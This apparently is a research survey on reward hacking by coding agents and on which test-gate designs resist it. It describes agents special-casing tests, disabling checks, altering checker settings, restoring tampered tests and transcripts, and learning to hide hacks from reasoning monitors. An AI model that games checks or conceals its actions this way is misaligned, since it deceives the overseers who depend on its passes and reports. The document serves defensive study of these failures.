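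A gap between visible and held-out test scores can appear even when nobody has optimized against the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 built a compiler under human supervision, and the compiler's developers worked from a different test suite of more than 900 C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that called a function with too many arguments, and the developers' suite had contained only valid programs. The median gap for autonomous agents on this task was 55 points, but a supervised project of 186,000 lines is too different from their work to serve as a proper control.

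Whether the gap comes from gaming or inability makes little difference to a team deciding whether to trust a pass, since the database with a gap of 65 points is equally broken either way. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because instructions and monitoring can discourage gaming, but an agent that cannot combine the features needs a smaller task or a better model. Goodhart's law also doesn't explain a gap caused by inability, which would exist even if nobody had made the tests a target.

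### Training on tests that a model can exploit

In reinforcement learning, a false pass earns the same reward as a sound one, so it can teach the model the wrong behavior. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 873 recorded solutions from the data used to train one coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the issue described. Most of these failures could be unintentional, but training still rewards them as successes.

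An agent can also earn a reward by retrieving the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that a badly prepared training task may still contain the project's later history, which is where Poolside's agent first found its fixes.

Models differ greatly in how readily they learn to exploit such weaknesses. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) trained models on an arithmetic game where they combined given numbers to reach a target. The models could cheat by rewriting the problem or the test, so the researchers checked the arithmetic separately. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, while the others got better at the game.

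The results changed when the models were first trained on example solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After training on this set, several models that had not cheated before began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually cheated 96% of the time, always by disabling the check in the test file. Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to cheat, and some smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

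For *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check. Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these checks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

The researchers then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

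In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B with reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks. The model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, which were not part of the training, but only slightly on impossible SWE-bench tasks. Other copies of the model, which the researchers had first trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward those copies for following the rules during the later training did not reduce the cheating.

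A comparison of two released models supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found exploits in 0.6% of V3's runs and 13.9% of R1-Zero's. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

These results show that training on weak tests can teach a model to exploit other tests, which supports the Qwen Team's view that the pressure is real. They do not support the team's use of the word "inevitable", because several models got better at the task instead, at least over the length of these experiments, which also used fairly small open models. Developers of the strongest models train for much longer, which gives a model more chances to find a weakness, but they also try to repair the tasks and penalize cheating.

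### Whether stronger models make a pass worth more

The evidence on capability seems to conflict. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but in Cursor's tests, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 lost much more than Opus 4.6 when the models could no longer look up published fixes. Very weak models may be unable to exploit a test at all. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports cheating rates in one training setup of 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45 to 50% for models with 7 to 8 billion.

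The findings conflict less than they seem to, because SpecBench measures whether the finished program works, while Cursor measured how the agent got its answer. A copied fix usually works, so a model can get better at building software and also look up more answers.

Two findings on HumanEval also appear to contradict each other. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing code was wrong more often when it came from a weaker model. But Iyengar found that wrong code was more likely to pass when it came from a stronger model. The share of wrong solutions that passed, called the false-pass rate m, ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking the 17 models by m gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. A likely reason is that a strong model's few remaining mistakes are subtle, while many of a weak model's solutions fail on any input.

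Both findings can be true because the value of a pass also depends on c, the share of all solutions that are correct. Suppose the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%, with the two values of m from HumanEval. In the last row, the stronger model gets harder work and m is assumed to stay the same.

| Model and tasks | Correct before the gate (c) | Wrong solutions that pass (m) | Passing solutions that are correct |
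|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 1.5% | 88% |
| Stronger model, same tasks | 90% | 31% | 97% |
| Stronger model, harder tasks | 50% | 31% | 76% |

On the same tasks, a pass from the stronger model is better evidence of correct code, although the gate catches a much smaller share of its mistakes. Most of the assurance now comes from the model instead of the gate. But teams tend to give stronger models harder work, and a pass on that work can be weaker evidence of correct code than the earlier model's pass on easier work, even if the stronger model never games a test.

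This gives some support to the view that a fixed gate loses value over time, even if models don't intend to cheat. Iyengar concludes that teams must remeasure a gate's errors whenever they change the model. The HumanEval figures cover only short functions and models no newer than GPT-4o, so 31% is not an estimate for current agents.

Models may also game tests more when tasks are harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models which used almost no exploits on its standard tasks used more on harder versions. A newer model that rarely cheats on routine work could therefore still cheat on the larger tasks that its abilities lead a team to give it.

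### Two experiments that would separate the explanations

The first experiment would distinguish gaming the tests from being unable to do the task, using tasks like those in SpecBench. Researchers would randomly split the single-feature tests and the combined tests each into a visible half and a hidden half. Some agents would work with the visible halves and others would get only the specification, with equal computing time.

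If agents passed visible tests much more often than hidden tests of the same kind, their code would be fitted to the tests they saw. If they failed visible and hidden combined tests equally often, the combinations would be too hard for them. If agents passed more hidden tests with the visible tests than with the specification alone, optimizing against the visible tests would have improved the code, even if some gap between visible and hidden pass rates remained.

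The second experiment would separate the effect of capability from that of training. A developer would take base models of several sizes and train two copies of each on the same tasks. One copy would train on repaired tests with the published fixes removed, and the other on the original tests with the fixes still accessible. Researchers would then test each copy on new tasks that it solves about half the time, so that larger models would not look better just because they found the tasks easier. They would record how often wrong code passed and how often the agent special-cased a test, tampered with one or looked up an answer.

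If capability itself weakens a pass, the larger models should do worse in both groups. If the cause is what developers reward, only the copies trained on exploitable tasks should get much worse with size. In that case, repairing the training tasks would do more to make a pass reliable than limiting the models' capability.

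## Which gate designs resist agents that optimize for them

Most teams cannot retrain the models they use, but they can choose which checks the code has to pass and where those checks run. Several research groups have tested such designs on agents that were told to cheat or had no honest way to pass. Each design blocks some ways to get a false pass but leaves others open.

### Running the tests out of the agent's reach

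Isolation means running the deciding tests on a copy of the finished files, out of the agent's reach, as Ghosh's Truthgate does. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuilds each program from the agent's source files and ignores any finished program the agent left behind. It runs the rebuilt program under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the score file. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) runs each hidden test in a separate process that returns only its own answer, so text that the program prints cannot be mistaken for a test result. In *sudo L7* (2026), an AI grader ignores any instruction files left in the workspace. A team could also isolate a scanner by having the host run it with the team's own settings. The agent could not switch off a rule in those settings, although it could still add a suppression to the code.

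Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how much each kind of protection contributes. They took 419 episodes of cheating on 178 tasks from three public benchmarks and worked out which ones each measure would have made impossible by itself. A separate environment for the tests did best. It closed the route on 82 to 95% of the tasks exposed to each of four problems:

- reading protected files
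- changing something the tests rely on
- handing in extra material along with the code
- faking the recorded result

Running the agent under an account with fewer permissions would have closed about half of the first two. Blocking internet access would have closed only 2%, because nearly all of these exploits were local, unlike the searches for published fixes described earlier. These figures are calculated from past runs, so they don't account for agents that might have looked for another route after finding one closed. None of the measures helped with gates that record a pass when something goes wrong or tests that accept incorrect work.

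In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told agents to pass 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench without doing the work. The tests originally ran in the agent's own workspace. The researchers then moved them out of it, and finally had a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, search for remaining weaknesses and repair them over up to 15 rounds. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

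| Share of attempts | Original | Tests moved out | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds, agent not given the test code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack succeeds, agent given the test code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt passes | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolating the tests more than halved the success rate of attacks by an agent that had not been given the test code, but made almost no difference for an agent that had. The agent with the code could no longer change the tests, but it could still get past them through the files it submitted, for example by making up answers that the checks accepted. Isolation is therefore much stronger if the tests are also secret. Because these agents were told to cheat, the rates show how easy the gates are to beat but are weak evidence of how often agents would try.

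The repairs could easily have made the gate reject honest work, so each one had to accept known good solutions, and a fresh agent then had to solve the task honestly. One repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have rejected a new one that needed an additional file. When Zeng and colleagues dropped these safeguards, only 71% of honest attempts passed. Even with the safeguards, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate on another set of tasks fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

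The experiment gives some support to the Qwen Team's argument for rebuilding gates continually, because attacks became less successful at every measured stage. A single repair based on up to 15 attacks did worse, with 73% of attacks still succeeding and 83% of honest attempts passing. A weaker model could also improve a gate against a stronger one, which is encouraging. But an agent that could read the test code still beat the repaired gate more than half the time.

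### Held-out tests

Held-out tests can catch special-casing, which isolation alone cannot, but studies disagree about how useful they are. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard programming problems and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They found that the hidden tests added little to the verdicts of a language model that read the finished code and judged whether it was a real attempt. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating. Hidden tests missed three solutions by Claude that relied on guesswork, because the benchmark's tests rarely covered the cases where the guesses were wrong.

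Gabor and colleagues were trying to detect cheating, though, while a gate has to detect faulty code. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were guesswork, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The researchers count those four as false alarms, but a team would want its gate to reject them. A judge that looks only for cheating would let them through.

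In *SpecBench*, by contrast, hidden tests exposed gaps of up to 100 points. One reason is that Zhao and colleagues wrote hidden tests that combined features, which no visible test did. *EvilGenie* drew its hidden and visible tests from the same pool, so code that handled the visible cases by any general method usually handled the hidden ones too. The programs in *SpecBench* were also far larger. A reader can easily spot a list of answers in a short function, but it is much harder to notice that two parts of a database don't share information. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large programs.

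A good hidden test therefore has to check something the visible tests do not, while staying within what the task requires. One task in *Multi-step SWE* is to build a program that lays out web pages, where most elements on a page have the same display setting. An element earns credit only if all of its layout values are right, so a program that always outputs the common setting earns nothing. Another task is to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Some of the test programs have to stop with an error, so an interpreter that never reports errors fails those tests.

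Such tests take work to write, and strict ones can reject correct code, as happened in SWE-ABS. They also become less effective once the agent uses their results to guide its next attempt. A team can slow this by telling the agent only that the code failed, or by keeping a second hidden set of tests that it runs once, just before release.

### Properties and reference programs

A property-based test checks a general statement on many generated inputs. It needs the property, a generator of valid inputs, and an oracle (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*).

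For the leap-year function, one such property is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The test picks a random starting year, runs the function on 400 consecutive years and counts how often it returns true. The version that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 gives 100. The version that returns true only for 2024 gives at most 1, and the one that always returns false gives 0. This one property therefore rejects all three faulty versions from the first section, even if the test's author never thought to check 1900.

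Property tests and example tests work better together than either does alone. A function can satisfy a property and still be wrong. For example, `y % 400 < 97` is true for exactly 97 years in every 400, as a leap-year function should be, but not the right 97. It calls 2023 a leap year, so the ordinary test on 2023 would catch it.

Language models can write these tests, with mixed results. Naziri and colleagues ran two tools that do this on ten widely used programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Forty-four duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. Of the other 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 and fixed 23. The tools found real bugs, but somebody had to sort them from the reports that nobody has confirmed. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models often wrote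 properties that did not hold for the program or were trivial, such as a function returning the right type of value. A test that checks only whether the leap-year function returns true or false would accept every version in the table.

A differential test runs the new code and a reference program on the same inputs and compares the results, much as Anthropic used its old Python service to check the Rust one. Nobody has to write down the expected results, but the method works only if there is a trustworthy reference.

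Comparison with a reference also depends on how well the checking code is protected from the agent. Zeng and colleagues attacked 53 tasks from KernelBench, in which a small program for a graphics processor has to match a reference program's output and run faster. In the original setup, 93% of Opus 5's attacks succeeded. Moving the comparison and the timing out of the agent's reach cut this to 3%, and the repairs cut it to zero. When the agent could read the checking code, 81% of attacks still succeeded after the repairs. A team that compares programs should therefore choose the inputs after the agent has finished, and choose enough of them that preparing answers in advance is impractical.

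### Proof checkers

Tests can try only some inputs, but a proof checker can cover all of them because it verifies a mathematical proof that the code meets a formal specification. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes what must be true before and after a function runs. An automated solver then checks that the code guarantees the "after" conditions whenever the "before" conditions hold. An agent cannot satisfy a complete specification by special-casing the test inputs, because the code must also be correct for inputs nobody has tried.

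A pass gives assurance only about the statement proved. Suppose the statement for the leap-year function is "if the function returns true, the year divides by 4". Every leap year does divide by 4, but all four versions in the first section's table satisfy this statement, so the gate would pass three wrong functions with valid proofs, including the one that always returns false.

Weak specifications also occur in serious projects. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites a tool that found ten faults in the specifications of six verified Dafny systems, each of which let an incorrect program pass the proof checker. *DafnyCert* produces evidence that a specification is weak or strong, which anyone can recheck with Dafny's tools. To show that a specification is weak, it runs two implementations on the same input, much as mutants are used to judge a test suite. Checking for weak specifications matters more when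 the same agent writes both the code and the specification, because an agent under pressure to pass could choose a specification that is easy to prove.

Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) also point out in *Fewer Assumptions by Design* that a Verus proof may contain assumptions that the checker accepts without proof. They wrote instructions that help an agent write strong specifications with few assumptions. A gate should at least list these assumptions, and a strict one would reject any that a person has not approved.

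A gate also needs to prevent the agent's files from changing the checker's settings. Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to prove a theorem in the language Lean. The gate rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment, and this isolation worked as designed, but the agent's files turned off the check that the verdict depended on. The run got full marks without a valid proof.

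Proofs are getting easier to produce, but the effort they take still limits their use. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Current models probably do better, but somebody still has to write a formal statement of what the code should do. Writing one is reasonable for a sorting function or an encryption library, but much harder for a web page that should be easy to use.

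### Judges, fixed rules and protected records

Tests check what the code does, while a language model acting as judge can also check how the agent produced it. In Truthgate, Ghosh compared such a judge against fixed rules on the short programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 runs, Opus 5.5 in 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 120. Each time it cheated, the agent had special-cased the incorrect test. No model passed a task whose tests contradicted each other, which cannot be done with a single special case.

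Nine more cheats came from runs in which the agents knew that a reviewer would read the transcript, bringing the total to 55. The judge, Sonnet 5.5 itself, caught all 55 and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. The fixed rules, which checked for signs like changed test files, network use, or test values in the code, caught 27 and also flagged 5 honest passes. They missed special cases that did not repeat a test value, such as a general rule that the agent had altered just enough to fit the tests.

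The perfect score is less impressive because the agents weren't hiding anything. When Ghosh asked each one for a final report, all 55 disclosed the special case, and a judge that read only the report caught all 55. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52. Asking for a report is therefore a very easy way to catch special cases, at least with these models. It would work less well with an agent that describes its code inaccurately, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the tests discussed earlier.

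Ghosh also scripted 140 cheats, many of them disguised, and 20 harmless runs to test whether the judge could detect concealed cheating. The judge classified all 160 correctly. But one person designed the whole study and invented the disguises, the tasks were single functions, and the judge came from the same model family as the agents. Gabor and colleagues report that on METR's longer and more complex tasks, a judge missed about 17% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest.

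False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. If 40 of 1,000 passing changes were gamed, a judge as accurate as Ghosh's would flag all 40, plus about 24 of the 960 honest ones. A person would then have to review about 64 changes to find the 40.

A judge also depends on the accuracy of the transcript it reads. In a scripted demonstration, an agent rewrote the transcript in its own workspace, and a simple stand-in for a judge then missed two actions that the protected record still showed. Real agents may seldom do this. Sonnet never edited its transcript in the 40 runs where it could have. The protected record also showed that in three runs Sonnet changed a test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the original, which could not be seen in the finished files.

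Zheng and colleagues found a larger benefit from outside evidence. Their system, which combines records kept by the host with AI auditors, gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 96% of those verdicts were right. A model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. The full check costs 5 to 10 dollars a run, and the part that needs no AI model takes less than two minutes. Much of the difference from Ghosh's result is probably because many of the tasks were more complicated and the system had to distinguish between a weakness in the task and an agent's use of it.

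*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that records the agent's reason for each action, which is usually missing from the record. The harness refuses to run a command unless the agent says what kind of action it is and why, then compares the stated kind with what changed on the disk. Two open models cheated in 49 runs on impossible tasks. The record exposed 44 of those runs, all through the agents' own explanations, such as one about replacing a formula with a table of expected values. The automatic comparison contradicted the agent in only 3 runs. As in Ghosh's study, most of the evidence came from candid agents, and a model trained against such a record might not remain candid.

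*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used language models as gates that accepted or refused each submission. The gates stopped most hacks, but most of the models accepted more hacks when they could see that the code had passed its tests. Even the models that let almost no hacks through refused some genuine solutions. Asking the agent to review its own code also helped, but most agents still delivered some hacks. The grader in *sudo L7* receives the test output, partly so that it can detect when an agent has rewritten the tests. A judge could perhaps detect rewritten tests without accepting more hacks if it assessed the code before seeing the test results.

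### One added sentence

The cheapest measure in Ghosh's study was a sentence at the end of Sonnet's instructions. He tried four on the same 60 impossible tasks.

| What the added sentence told the agent | Runs that cheated, of 60 |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

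With the sentences, Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks, compared with 29 before, so they did no large harm to its performance on those tasks. The plain rule worked best, although it mentions no observer. This suggests that the prospect of getting caught is not the whole explanation, but Ghosh's data cannot separate its effect from that of a clearer statement of what the user wants.

Agents could also have moved their cheating to places they thought were unmonitored. Ghosh tested this by offering Sonnet an extra command line and falsely describing it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated in 4 of 60 runs, but never through that command line. The sentence has to be there from the start because in 16 of the 55 cases, the special case was in the first version of the code, before the agent had run any tests.

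In *ImpossibleBench*, instructions against cheating made much less difference on large projects than on short problems. Such instructions are also weak protection during training. Hu and colleagues trained four open models with tests that were easy to bypass, and the instructions described the tests' weaknesses. Forbidding the models to exploit these weaknesses delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it, because every successful hack still earned a reward.

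### Permission to report failure

An agent given a faulty test can only cheat or fail, unless the gate also accepts a report that the task cannot be completed as written. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents hand a task back to a person greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models but had less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Ghosh saw a similar effect in a small pilot with the model Qwen3.5-4B. The instructions forbade editing the tests and asked the agent to say so if they could not all pass. In all 12 runs, the agent reported that the task was not done. Ghosh then did 12 more runs without that request, and in half of them he also told the agent that reporting failure would block a release. The agent claimed to be done in 4 of these 12 runs, although it mentioned the problem in its reports.

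More recent studies have tried to make the permission precise. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents could write "ABORT" and explain why. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) told agents to follow the specification when a test contradicts it, leave that test failing, and explain the conflict. This is clearer than a general request for honesty because the agent knows in advance which of the two the user cares about. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* also scores how accurately the agent diagnoses the fault, because a vague complaint about the tests does little to help a team fix them.

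If agents are allowed to stop and report a problem, somebody has to read the reports, and an agent could use them to avoid tasks that are merely hard. This permission helps only if the agent notices that something is wrong, so it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. In training, a report would have to earn some reward, or the model would learn that an undetected hack earns more.

### Penalizing shortcuts during training

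A developer can also try to train the model not to game the gates. *The Verification Horizon* describes two measures, which the Qwen Team tested separately. The first is a filter that removes badly specified tasks before training. An AI judge explores each task and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The judge agreed with human labels more on clarity than on whether the tests match the instructions, which is harder to judge. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

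The second measure is a monitor that checks everything the agent does during training against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the page with the original fix, and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stage of training, another AI agent looks through recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds them to the list. On three versions of SWE-bench, the monitor cut the share of attempts that passed by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

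These are large effects, but they depend on how the Qwen Team labeled hacking. An attempt counted as hacked if it triggered the same monitor that had shaped the training. If the model had learned a shortcut that was not on the monitor's list, passes that used it would have counted as clean. The total pass rate, clean and hacked together, fell from about 69% to 61%. Some of the new clean passes probably came from tasks that the model used to pass by looking up the answer and could now solve without doing so.

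The 28.57% also doesn't measure how much of the code was faulty, because many of the monitor's patterns concern answer retrieval, and a copied fix usually works. In an earlier analysis of the training tasks, attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the harness passed less often than average, perhaps because the Qwen Team had already blocked the easiest ways to tamper, or because agents tampered when they were stuck.

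A more serious worry is that training against a monitor teaches the model to hide its hacks. According to Ghosh's summary, Baker and colleagues (2025) had a monitor read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. This monitor caught 95% of the instances of two common hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. When they trained the model heavily against the monitor, it kept hacking but learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning. The models in Hu and colleagues' experiments often hid their hacks even though the training didn't reward concealment. Two of the four models left the hack out of their reasoning, or presented it as legitimate, in nearly every case.

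The Qwen Team's monitor checks an agent's actions, which are harder to hide than its reasoning because opening a web page leaves a trace whatever the agent writes. The 0.56% figure would still be more convincing if a second monitor, kept out of training like a held-out test, had found the same drop.

The kind of judge that gives the reward also affects what a model learns. For web pages, the Qwen Team first used judges that read the code and looked at screenshots, and models learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer code. The team avoided this problem with a judge that scored recordings of simulated clicks through the page, because extra code no longer raised the score when the page had to work. Models trained with this judge also did better in tests.

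### People who review a sample

People cannot review every change, but they can read a sample, as several of these research groups did. In *EvilGenie*, people examined every submission that an automatic method flagged, then spot-checked some of the rest.

Reviewing the flagged changes removes false alarms, but only reviewing a random sample of the unflagged ones can show what the automatic checks miss. In the example above, the judge left 936 of the 1,000 changes unflagged. If people carefully read a random 100 of these and found nothing wrong, the share of faulty changes among the 936 would probably be below 3%, because a 3% share would produce such a clean sample only about 5% of the time. As many as 28 of the unflagged changes could still be faulty. Halving this limit would take about twice as many reviews.

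The sample of changes that people review has to be random, and the team should draw it after the agent has finished, so that the agent cannot take more care over those changes. Reviewers also need to see the record of the run, because the final code won't show whether the agent changed a test and then restored it.

Bobadilla and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of developers failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Deliberate sabotage is probably harder to spot than a special case written to pass a test, but the figure is a reason not to treat human approval as proof. Reviewers are likely to do better if they have a specific question to answer, such as whether the code would work on inputs the tests leave out.

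User complaints are another kind of human review, and they take almost no effort to collect. The Qwen Team analyzed about 536,000 exchanges between professional programmers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the programmers' replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive. The rest were neutral, often because the programmer simply moved on to the next request. Complaints are therefore fairly good evidence of faults, but their absence is weak evidence that the code is right.

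### Which routes each design closes

The table treats each design as if a team used it alone. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above and are less certain for large programs.

| Design | Behavior nobody tested | Special-casing | Test tampering | Answer retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stays open | Stays open | Mostly closed | Closed only if the agent also loses access to the answers |
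| Held-out tests similar to the visible ones | Slightly reduced | Crude cases caught | Closed if the tests run in isolation | Stays open |
| Held-out tests that combine features | Reduced | Mostly caught | Closed if the tests run in isolation | Stays open |
| Property-based and differential tests | Reduced where the property or reference is right | Mostly caught if the inputs are secret | Closed if the tests run in isolation | Stays open |
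| Proof checker | Closed for whatever the formal statement covers | Closed for whatever the formal statement covers | Closed if the agent cannot change the checker or add assumptions | Stays open |
| Judge reading a protected record | Slightly reduced | Mostly caught on small tasks | Mostly caught | Mostly caught |
| Fixed rules on a protected record | Stays open | About half caught | Known signs caught | Known signs caught |
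| Added instructions and permission to report failure | Stays open | Less frequent | Less frequent | Less frequent |
| Monitor during training | Stays open | Known patterns less frequent | Known patterns less frequent | Known patterns much less frequent |
| People reviewing a random sample | Some faults found | Some cases found | Found if reviewers see the record | Found if reviewers see the record |
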